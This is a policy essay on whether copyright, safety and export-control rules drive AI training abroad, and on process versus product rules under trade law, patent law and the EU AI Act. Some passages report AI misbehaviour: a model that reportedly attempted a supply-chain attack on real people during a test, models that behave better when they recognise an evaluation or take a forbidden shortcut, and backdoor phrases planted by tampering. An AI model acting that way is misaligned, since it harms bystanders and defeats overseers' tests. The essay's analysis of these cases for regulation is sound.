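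A rule that requires permission from each rightsholder could cost a developer many times more than a licence fee. A smelter can buy a filter to meet a pollution rule, but a developer with billions of items in its dataset may not be able to find all the owners, and any of them can refuse. The developer then loses the value of the missing data and risks damages if it makes a mistake. The form of a rule therefore probably affects relocation more than its strictness on paper does. India's proposed blanket licence, for instance, would let developers pay to use the data, while a permission rule might stop them from using it.

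An AI developer also has better places to go than a polluting firm does. A firm escaping pollution rules often has to give up reliable power, skilled workers and nearby suppliers, because the lax countries tend to be poor. Those losses are a large part of A, and they help to explain why rich countries kept so much dirty industry. Countries with permissive copyright rules include Japan and Singapore, which are rich and well equipped, and the United States may turn out to be permissive too because of fair use.

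Moving costs are lower too, at least for a developer that rents its computing. Moving an aluminium smelter means abandoning one plant and paying for another. A training run lasts weeks or months on rented machines, and when it ends, the developer can do the next one elsewhere while the data centre takes another customer. Plant costs mattered most in Ederington and colleagues' results, so this is the strongest reason to expect training to relocate easily. A developer that has spent billions on its own data centre is in a position much closer to that of a smelter's owner, though it can still use the data centre to answer customers' questions while training its next model abroad.

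AI training is also less tied to where its workers live, because engineers can run a training job from another continent, while a smelter's workers have to live near it. The clustering that keeps AI companies in a few cities therefore limits where they put their offices more than where they train their models.

A finished model can cross a border in hours at almost no cost, which no industry in the factory data could match. But shipping costs stopped being a significant influence once Ederington and colleagues allowed for plant costs, so free transport alone doesn't mean that training will leave at the first sign of a rule. Evidence from American electricity markets suggests that free transport matters most when there is spare capacity just across the border.

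The need for power and capital, however, limits relocation, because only some countries have the chips and electricity for a large training run. In a country without them, a permissive copyright law is of little use to a developer until someone builds a data centre, so training is hardly more mobile than smelting in the short run. Both industries also seek cheap energy. *The impacts of energy prices on industrial foreign investment location*, a study of company takeovers in 41 countries, found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two countries raised cross-border acquisitions by 3.2%, with the strongest response in energy-intensive industries.

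It is easy to blame relocation on the wrong cause. If a country has both expensive electricity and a strict copyright law, developers may train elsewhere because of the electricity, in which case relaxing the copyright law would not bring them back. Early pollution studies made this mistake, and research on where AI companies train their models could repeat it.

The last difference is in how a move affects the strict country, which the firm's inequality leaves out. When battery recycling moved to Mexico, the lead moved with it, so Americans living near the old plants breathed cleaner air while Mexican infants were harmed. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so relocation cancels the benefit of the rule, which is why the EU now charges for the carbon in some imports.

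Training on copyrighted books resembles carbon emissions more than lead pollution, because moving it abroad doesn't remove the harm at home. If a developer moves its training from Manchester to Virginia, a British novelist loses the chance of a licence fee, and the model still competes with the novelist's books when the developer sells it in Britain. A safety rule meant to stop a developer from building a dangerous model has the same problem, since the model can cause damage from anywhere. Some harms are local, such as a data centre's noise and its demand on the power grid, and a country that loses the data centre avoids those. For the other harms, even a small amount of relocation can defeat the purpose of a rule, because a single model trained abroad can serve every customer in the strict country, whereas a battery recycler that moved to Mexico took only its own share of the pollution with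 it.

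## Whether AI developers have moved their training

The evidence on where developers train their models consists of companies' own statements, inventories of data centres and a few well-reported cases. Nobody publishes a record comparable to the factory censuses and trade statistics that let economists trace pollution havens.

### What would count as a move

In a convincing case, a country would introduce or tighten a rule on training, and a developer would then move its training elsewhere or pick another country for a new site. Cheaper electricity, better access to chips or more willing investors would not explain the choice. Ideally, a similar developer that the rule did not affect would have stayed.

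A developer that has always trained in a permissive country does not meet this test, even if it sells its models in strict ones. An American company that has always trained in Texas and sells in London benefits from the difference between the two laws, and British novelists are no better off than if it had moved. But British copyright law did not cause Britain to lose that training, and loosening the law might not attract it. A map of data centres would look the same in both cases, so the order of events is needed to tell them apart.

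Some moves would not appear on a map of data centres. Strict pollution rules diverted new investment more than they pushed out existing plants. If AI rules have a similar effect, a company might decide not to build a data centre in Manchester, and the map would not show that decision. The map would also stay the same if a developer moved only its crawler and its dataset.

The closest thing to an example of a developer moving its training because of copyright law is Stability AI, which argued in its defence against Getty Images that it had created its model outside the UK. People who think copyright law drives training abroad would expect British companies to do this. But a British start-up that rents its computing might well use American machines whatever the copyright law, because most of the machines are there. Nothing in the case showed that Stability AI had trained in Britain first and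 then left.

### Warnings and threats

Responding to a 2019 request for views from the US Patent and Trademark Office, OpenAI predicted "disastrous ramifications" from copyright barriers. In December 2023 it told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted ...". That statement was about access to data, and only implied that developers would train leading models outside Britain if they could not get the material there. Needing copyrighted material would not necessarily force them to leave, because they can license it, as OpenAI does with Reddit's posts.

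Rättzén had seen no relocation by 2024, but thought it "may only be a matter of time". In March 2026 the UK government did not report that any developer had left, and still described its evidence on how copyright affects AI development as "limited and uncertain". It reasonably expects most training to take place in the most permissive countries, and regards copyright as one reason among several. Some AI and research-sector respondents told it that even the opt-out exception it first proposed would be more restrictive than other countries' rules, and so would not make Britain competitive.

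The best-known threat to leave the EU also came from OpenAI. In May 2023 Reuters reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave if the AI Act proved too onerous (cited in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Within days Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act the following year, and OpenAI continued to sell there. Altman was talking about withdrawing the product, which a company can do without moving any training. The relocation argument is about companies moving their training while continuing to sell in the EU.

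SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so companies could not avoid the bill by moving. The governor vetoed it that September, so neither claim was tested. A year later, California passed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models.

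A company can easily make such a threat, and legislators have no good way to check it. OpenAI stayed, but that is not strong evidence that its threat was empty, because a company has no reason to carry out a threat if it gets what it wants. The EU was still negotiating the Act when Altman spoke, and California's bill never became law.

Abiri disputes the economic reasoning behind the threats, arguing that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability "creates paralysis". He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. His claim about uncertainty fits AI badly, because American developers have built more computing capacity than anyone else while facing dozens of copyright suits and not knowing whether fair use covers what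 they do.

### Where the large clusters are

Data centres identifiable as built for AI had a worldwide capacity of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). The United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, with the most in Texas, Virginia and Tennessee. Companies' published plans would raise the world total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030 and the American share to 73%.

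By mid-2026, the five largest AI data centres known to Epoch AI were all in the United States. The last column of the table converts each site's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022.

| Site | State | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX's AI division | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, used by Anthropic | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
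| Stargate Abilene, used by OpenAI | Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 alone has about 90 times the computing power that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. None of the five is in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters. American developers already train models away from their offices, so a company's threat to leave a state is weak evidence of where its chips will go.

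These capacity figures are only a rough guide to where training happens, because companies also use data centres to answer customers' questions and do other work. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to the developers of the most advanced models. Counts for China are also unreliable. The 2030 inventory lists 2.5 gigawatts of AI capacity there, but *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts all Chinese data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States, and notes that published estimates for China differ 15-fold.

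The United States led in AI computing before the legal dispute over training began. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the country had about 70% of the computing performance in its dataset at the start of 2019, years before any American court ruled on training a generative model, and about 75% in March 2025. Most developers in the United States started there, close to cloud companies, investors and engineers, rather than moving there to escape a stricter law.

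AI developers have also stayed in the United States while its copyright law was uncertain. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case over its library of pirated books, and its largest known site is in Indiana. This could reflect confidence in fair use, or it could mean that copyright costs are small compared with the cost of computing. A ruling against OpenAI in the Manhattan litigation would be a much better test of whether developers will move than anything so far, because the country where the most training happens would suddenly have a strict rule.

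Britain has the strictest copyright law of the five jurisdictions compared earlier, yet it ranks third in the 2030 inventory, with 1.4 gigawatts. That counts against the idea that strict copyright law drives data centres away. It doesn't prove that developers will train models there, because a company may use its British chips only to run finished models for customers.

Research suggests that electricity is the main influence on where companies build data centres. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that energy, governance and digital connections jointly shape the choice. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that the time it takes to get power matters most and that energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. Its model concerns the returns on data centres, not copyright, but the result suggests that training rules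 may deter developers more through delays than through licence fees, which are a cost like a tax. A rule that held up a training run for a year while the developer looked for rightsholders would waste the time that investors are paying to save.

### Japan, Singapore and the Gulf

Japan and Singapore provide the closest thing to a test of whether permissive copyright rules attract AI training. Japan's broad exception for data analysis took effect in January 2019 and Singapore's in November 2021. If copyright were a leading reason for choosing where to train, both countries should have gained a noticeable share of the world's AI computing since then.

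The available figures show no such gain. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, countries other than the United States and China together had about 10% of computing performance in both early 2019 and March 2025. Japan and Singapore could have increased their shares within that 10%, and computing grew in absolute terms almost everywhere. The dataset is also incomplete, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that an apparent Chinese surge around 2022 may not have been real. Still, the data should show a large shift towards the two permissive countries if there had been one. Both also rank below Britain in planned AI capacity for 2030.

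What has been built in Japan and Singapore probably has causes other than copyright law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists private clusters that SoftBank, Fujitsu, NEC and other firms operate or have announced in Japan. Those three firms are Japanese and have good reasons to build at home. For Singapore, it lists S$270 million that the government has committed to expanding the national supercomputing centre and related training. Singapore also stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much power and land, so its generous copyright exception was introduced when a developer would have struggled to build a data centre there.

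Singapore's role is also easy to overestimate. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in August 2026 that customers billed in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). But according to Nvidia's filings, more than 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

Some of the largest announced projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI and several partners, including the Emirati company G42, then announced a one-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE. The two sides cited plentiful energy, Emirati investment and the billions of people close enough for the data centres to serve. The United States also wanted the region to build on American rather than Chinese technology. Neither side gave copyright as a main reason.

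OpenAI did not close any site in a country with strict rules to build in the Emirates, so at most this is new capacity that might have gone elsewhere. The plans may also shrink. In the 2030 inventory, only the United States, China and Britain have 1.4 gigawatts or more, so the Emirates would have well under a third of the announced campus by then. Some of the capacity that is built will be used only to run models for customers in the region, not to train them.

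### Chinese firms in South-East Asia

The best evidence that a rule can lead developers to move their training comes from Chinese companies, which cannot legally buy the most advanced American chips. The United States has restricted exports of these chips since October 2022, and in April 2025 it moved to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. For most of this period, the rules did not stop a Chinese company from using restricted chips in another country over the internet.

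*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (Irish Times, November 2025), a Financial Times report, says that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centres across South-East Asia. Two people with direct knowledge described a steady increase in offshore training since the April restriction. Chinese companies typically leased the data centres from non-Chinese owners, which complied with American law at the time.

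The practice became common enough to have a name, 外训内推, roughly "train abroad, run at home". Training needs the best chips, while a finished model can run on weaker ones. According to 华尔街见闻, renting chips remotely was mostly legal, with three exceptions. Companies on an American blacklist needed permission to rent restricted computing, and it was illegal to hide the real customer behind a shell company or to smuggle the chips back to China.

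DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is subject to the same American rules as the firms that moved their training abroad, but it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans took effect. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it trained in China, where engineers from the chipmaker Huawei were working at its headquarters. This is what one would expect if the chip rules caused the other firms to move, since DeepSeek already had enough chips and they needed more. But DeepSeek is only one company, and its work with Huawei may have been a separate reason to stay.

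The same explanation partly fits construction in the region. Contracted data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that Chinese firms dominate the region's market for rented computing. But American technology companies, which can buy the same chips at home, are also spending billions of dollars in Malaysia (Satariano and Wu, 2026, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*). Chinese companies also wanted computing there for the region's growing e-commerce business. The American rule therefore explains only part of the boom, and nobody has measured how much.

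It is less clear whether Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has moved its training. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of breaking the export rules by using Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He said only "likely", so the chips may have been used for something else. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the company's search for computing capacity extended to Europe, mainly to run finished models, though it also asked about training clusters.

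Moonshot may also have gained access to banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a deal to rent 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to train a leading model from scratch. A company that can get enough smuggled chips at home has less reason to train abroad, just as a developer that can quietly ignore a copyright rule has less reason to move.

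Chinese companies tried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad after hearing that Washington might restrict remote access to it. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that a major cloud provider discussed reserving capacity and that smaller AI developers were considering approaching suppliers in South-East Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that data centres already providing this computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

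The second rule's effects appeared within two weeks. Nvidia told partners including Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Lenders delayed extending loans to a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients. ByteDance has Thai approval for a $24.8 billion project to add TikTok servers there, but may now struggle to fill it with American chips. The same insider expects Chinese companies to build more data centres at home with domestic chips next year, even if that is slower and less profitable. This would move some training back to China.

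### Why avoiding an export control is different

The Chinese case is strong evidence that training is easy to move. Large companies moved some of their most demanding work abroad by signing leases, and the increase in work abroad was noticeable about seven months after the H20 restriction. The case is much weaker evidence that a copyright or safety rule would make companies move their training.

Alibaba had a great deal to gain from moving its training abroad, because staying in China meant using worse chips or too few of them. Leasing also kept the cost of moving low. A modest licence fee gives a developer a far weaker reason to move. A permission rule that put essential data out of reach would be more like the chip ban, and developers might respond to it similarly.

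The rules also have different aims. The US government wants to keep Chinese companies from acquiring certain capabilities, and training in Malaysia defeats that aim even if no American uses the model. A condition on sales in the United States would give it little leverage over these companies, because their main market is China, whose government does not want to keep the models out. A country with a strict copyright law is usually also a market the developer wants, so it keeps some leverage after the developer moves its training abroad.

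American law can also apply to chips abroad. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing its restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". BIS can attempt this because Nvidia is an American company and US export law still applies to its chips after they reach Malaysia. British copyright law does not apply in this way to a copy of a novel on a server in Virginia.

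China's rules kept some training in the country. Chinese technology companies may not send private data abroad, so when a Chinese client wants a model customised on its own records, the developer has to do that training in China, the only place the records exist. British copyright law is easier to avoid because a developer can usually find the same novels on a server in another country.

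## Rules on the process and rules on the product

A country that cannot stop developers from training models abroad can still set conditions on the models its residents use. Product rules concern what a model is or does, such as a ban on chatbots that reproduce whole chapters of novels. Process rules concern how the developer made the model, such as a ban on training on novels without a licence. A regulator can apply a product rule by examining the finished model. To apply a process rule to a model trained abroad, the regulator has to find out how the developer trained it, and the model itself may contain no evidence of this.

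Regulators often combine rules on the process with rules on the product. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the code's copyright chapter covers crawling. If a website allows search engines but forbids AI training, Google should list the site in its search results and keep it out of the training data. The same chapter asks developers to prevent their models from generating infringing outputs. A developer could follow the crawling rules and still sell a model that reproduces song lyrics, or ignore those rules and filter its outputs well enough that customers never see protected text.

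### Methods that leave a trace

Trade lawyers faced this problem long before AI, and they call the way a good is made its process and production method, or PPM. The usual test is whether the method leaves a "physical trace" in the good, as Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021) puts it. The OECD's *Processes and Production Methods (PPMs)* (1997) calls a method product-related if it affects the product's characteristics, and non-product-related if it has no discernible effect on them. Pesticide sprayed on a field can end up in the lettuce, so a rule on spraying is product-related. A computer chip is the same whether or not the factory cleaned it with an ozone-depleting solvent, so a rule on the solvent is non-product-related. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, notes that palm oil from cleared forest is also physically almost identical to palm oil from a sustainable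 plantation.

The trace matters because it usually indicates where the harm occurs. Pesticide residue harms people in the country that imports the lettuce, so that country has an obvious reason to object. The solvent does its damage at the factory and in the ozone layer. The OECD therefore divides non-product-related methods by whether the damage reaches a neighbouring country, species that several countries share, or the whole planet, or stays in the producing country. It considers the case for common standards weakest in the last group.

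Trade law also covers product-related methods more clearly than other methods. The OECD wrote in 1997 that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical standards covered only product-related methods, though *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement* treats the agreement's coverage of production methods as unsettled.

### The trace test applied to AI

| What the rule concerns | Trace in the finished model? | Reason |
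|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Yes | Users can draw the text out of the weights |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes, though tests may miss them | The capability is a property of the weights |
| Unlicensed data that left no recoverable copy | None that anyone can link to a particular work | The data changed the weights, but nobody can get the work back out |
| Personal data | Sometimes | Some models can disclose a person's details and others cannot |
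| Energy used in training | No | Coal and wind power produce the same weights |
| Working conditions of data labellers | Usually no | Underpaid and well-paid workers can produce the same labels |
| Security during training | No for theft, yes for tampering | A thief leaves the original unchanged, while a saboteur alters it |
| Developer's internal use before release | No | The use happens before any sale, and there may never be one |

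Memorised text gives national rules their easiest way to reach a model trained abroad. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court treated memorised song lyrics that a model reproduced as infringing copies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Even in such cases, the model's weights cross the border only if a customer downloads them.

Unlicensed data that left no recoverable copy is the hardest entry, and most of the copyright dispute is about it. Every training text leaves a literal trace because it shifts the weights slightly. But nobody can look at a trillion numbers and attribute one of those shifts to a particular novel, so there is no trace by the OECD's standard of a discernible effect. If a researcher later finds a prompt that makes the model recite the novel, the novel moves to the first row of the table, even though the model has not changed.

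This entry also shows that a product can cause harm where it is sold without carrying a trace of how it was made. A foreign-trained model competes with British novelists once it enters Britain, so the harm arrives with the product, as it does with pesticide. But the model carries no more evidence of its origins than palm oil does. Britain therefore has a stronger reason to object than the trace test suggests, though its case is harder to prove.

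A similar distinction applies to personal data. A model that gives out a private citizen's address when asked contains a trace of the data, but another model trained on the same web page may have retained only the general form of an address. Filters complicate this, because a developer can stop its chatbot from giving out the address while the address remains in the weights. The filter protects people while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but does little once the developer publishes the weights.

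The test separates the energy used to train a model from the energy used to run it. The energy a model needs to answer a question is a characteristic of the product, and a regulator with a copy of the weights can measure it. Training emissions are part of the process and have already occurred by the time the model is sold.

Labellers write and rank answers for fine-tuning. Poor working conditions might affect the model if exhausted labellers ranked answers carelessly, but a rule on their wages or hours is meant to protect the workers, and the harm to them stays in the country where they work. This is the OECD's weakest case for common standards, though many consumers care about such harm, as they do with palm oil.

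Security during training has to address two risks, theft of the weights and tampering with the training data. The danger from theft is the stolen copy, which the thief can run in any country, while the developer's own model is unchanged. Someone who tampers with the data can plant a hidden flaw in the model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards. Every copy the developer sells will have that flaw, but a buyer who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it.

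Internal use is the hardest case for a rule that applies at the point of sale, because nothing is sold. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act can still apply. The Act covers foreign providers when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", and its definitions don't exclude systems that a company keeps to itself. On this reading, the Act covers an unreleased model in California that makes decisions about customers in France. The reading is less helpful when a developer uses the model only for research on its next model.

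A model can cause harm without being sold to anyone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that during one test the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, against real people unconnected to the test. AISI was running the model, not Anthropic, but a developer that runs a similar model internally takes a similar risk.

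### The argument for regulating only outputs

If process rules are this awkward, a state could drop them and regulate only what models produce. Rättzén sets out the case for doing this in copyright law. The complaints that authors and publishers have filed in American courts are mostly about competition from AI-generated work, and much less about copying. Each author's work is also a tiny share of the training data. If a developer trains on a billion works, removing one novel would barely change the model.

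The legal advantage of rules on the product is larger, because a country can already act against infringing outputs that reach its own users, wherever the developer trained the model. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the UK competition regulator's Publisher Conduct Requirement applies its duties on attribution and on grounding answers in sources only to AI services shown to users in the UK.

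The same reasoning applies to safety. A regulator that wants to keep dangerous models off its market can test every model and refuse those that fail. It doesn't need access to foreign records and can treat domestic and foreign developers alike. A rule on the product also covers models whose history nobody can reconstruct, such as one that a London company distilled from the answers of a model trained in Texas.

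For copyright, though, an output rule gives up most of the protection that a strict training rule provides. Copyright covers an author's expression and leaves style, genre and ideas free for anyone to use. Most AI-generated works use only these free elements, as Rättzén's loophole argument assumes. A model trained on 500 detective novels can write another one, and none of the 500 novelists has a claim unless the new novel repeats recognisable passages from theirs. Parliament could extend copyright to style, but that would also restrict human novelists, who borrow style all the time. An output rule is easy to enforce across borders partly because it requires so little of developers.

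Testing the finished model also does nothing about harm that occurs during production. Even a perfect test would not raise a badly paid labeller's wages or reduce the emissions from a training run.

### When tests of the finished model are unreliable

Regulating outputs also requires tests that predict how a model will behave in use. Ordinary goods can be hard to test too. The OECD notes that inspectors sometimes cannot easily verify a characteristic of a product, or would need very sophisticated tests to do so. The product may then need a certificate stating how it was made. For example, timber can carry the pine nematode, a tiny worm that damages forests in the importing country. To keep out such pests, the country can require a particular heat treatment instead of inspecting every plank. This is a process rule whose purpose is to control a property of the product.

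Unlike timber, a model may behave differently when its input suggests a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 included the question of whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

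A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted results substantially, in one direction when the description was right and in the other when it was wrong.

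In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is compatible with OpenAI's, despite appearing to contradict it, because the line identified the task as a test and also hinted at what the test measured. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

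Questioning a model can't replace observing its behavior. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

So a regulator that relies only on tests might approve a model that behaves well only when tested, as Fable 5.2 may have done, or reject one that would have been safer in use than in the test, as OpenAI's results suggest. This is a good argument for rules on the process as well, such as duties to keep records of the training data, run checks during training and protect the model from tampering. In trade-law terms, these rules would count as product-related, like the heat treatment, because they exist to control a property of the model.

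Heating timber to a known temperature kills the worm, but no developer has a training method for reliably making a model behave the same in tests and in use, so a regulator cannot yet require one. For now, process rules on safety can give the regulator better evidence about a model but no guarantee. Process rules also do not help with copyright unless someone can check the records.

### Patent law and goods made abroad

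Patent law has dealt with a version of the relocation problem. Suppose a company holds a British patent on a process for making a drug. A competitor uses the process in a country where the company has no patent and ships the tablets to Britain. Under the older rules in many countries, the competitor did not infringe the patent, because it covered the use of the process, which took place abroad. A 1986 report by the US House of Representatives, which Rättzén quotes, found "no policy justification for encouraging such overseas production".

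The United States, Britain and other European countries closed this gap, and the WTO's treaty on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, extended the solution to WTO members generally. Article 28 in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement* lets the owner of a process patent stop others from using the process, and from using, selling or importing "at least the product obtained directly by that process". The tablets need not contain any trace of the process, and may be chemically identical to tablets that someone else made by a lawful method. WTO members therefore already enforce one process rule at the border without requiring the product to show how it was made.

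The patent owner usually cannot get into a foreign factory, so Article 34 lets a court order the defendant to prove that it used a different process. Countries must presume infringement in at least one of two situations: when the product is new, or when the defendant probably used the patented process and the owner could not find out which process was used despite reasonable efforts. The court must take into account the defendant's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

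TRIPS gives less protection to the owners of chip layouts, the designs for arranging circuits on a chip. Article 36 prohibits selling a product with a copied layout only as long as the product still contains it. A court that applied this trace test to AI would ask whether the weights contain a copy of the novel, whereas under the patent approach it would ask only whether the developer had used the novel.

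Rättzén suggests that copyright could follow the patent approach, and drafts a clause to do this. Under it, anyone who places an AI model on the home market would be liable for infringement if the model's development or deployment involved mining protected works without permission, wherever the mining took place. A second paragraph would let each country write its own exceptions. Because the law would apply to the sale, which happens at home, the British novelist would have a claim over a model trained in Virginia without having to show that the weights contain her book.

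Politicians have proposed similar rules. In Britain, Baroness Kidron's amendment to a 2025 data bill would have required models marketed in the country to comply with UK copyright law, including during training (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The amendment did not become law. The European Parliament has called for models whose training breaks EU copyright rules to be "barred from being placed or made available on the EU market", wherever they were trained. This call is not legally binding (*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*).

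Rättzén himself raises most of the objections to the patent comparison. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, the extent of an author's protection depends "exclusively" on the law of the country where the author claims it. If Britain penalises copying in Virginia, it arguably intrudes on a matter for American law. His clause reduces the problem by making the British sale the infringing act, but it still regulates the foreign copying indirectly.

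Patent law also has explicit permission to cover imports, in Article 5quater of the Paris Convention. This older treaty on patents and trade marks gives the owner of a process patent the same rights over imported products as the importing country grants over domestic ones. No copyright treaty has an equivalent, and Rättzén thinks one could read that absence, together with the Berne Convention, as a prohibition. That seems a stretch, since the Berne Convention sets minimum standards and lets countries protect authors more generously at home. Still, he would prefer to revise the treaties, which would be hard. Few people dispute that infringing a valid patent is wrong, but countries disagree about whether training on protected works is. Japan and Singapore deliberately allow such training, and they would have to agree to help other countries penalise it.

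The practical differences are at least as serious. A drug company can search the British patent register before it ships tablets to Britain. Copyright is automatic, so no complete register exists, and a developer with billions of training items cannot check who owns them all. Damages would also vary widely between countries. American law allows up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so a million works could cost a developer as much as $150 billion. Rättzén notes that an individual author might receive only a nominal sum in countries without fixed damages of this kind.

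The patent rule on burden of proof doesn't fit AI models well either. The patent presumption applies when the defendant sells a product identical to the one the patented process makes. A novelist has no such product to compare with the model. Legislators would need another trigger for the presumption, such as evidence that the model can continue passages from the book, but Rättzén's draft does not include one.

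A state could avoid some of these problems by leaving copyright as it is and putting the duty in an AI law, with a fine for breaking it. The Berne Convention does not regulate AI laws. The EU has chosen this route. Rättzén finds the distinction between AI law and copyright law artificial if the AI law copies copyright standards, because territoriality protects state sovereignty, and a foreign state's decision to permit training loses some of its value under either. But the same is true of heat-treated timber, where the exporting country's decision not to require the treatment is worth less once its customers insist on it.

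## The EU's rule for models trained outside the EU

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to regulate training abroad by setting conditions on selling models at home. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained the model entirely in Texas. The Act is fairly clear about which developers it covers, but lawyers disagree about how much the copyright duty requires of a company that never copied anything in Europe.

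### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and wherever the model was trained. A provider does this when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Selling access over the internet and publishing the weights for download both count.

A developer can't avoid the Act by selling only a finished chatbot and keeping the underlying model to itself. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds its model into its own product and supplies that product in the EU normally places the model on the market too. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception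 does not cover models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before it launches the model. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU even if the data, the chips and most of the staff are elsewhere. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk.

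Several of the Act's duties bear on training.

| Duty | What the developer must do | How it applies to training abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Record the training process, the type and origin of the data, the computing used and the energy consumed | Covers the whole process; the AI Office can ask for the record |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and with opt-outs in particular | Disputed |
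| Public summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | Covers content collected anywhere |
| Notification, Article 52 | Tell the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, or once it is known that it will | Can apply before a foreign training run ends |
| Systemic risk, Article 55 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware | Covers risks from development, and security at the foreign data centre |

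Open-source developers whose models pose no systemic risk can skip the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary.

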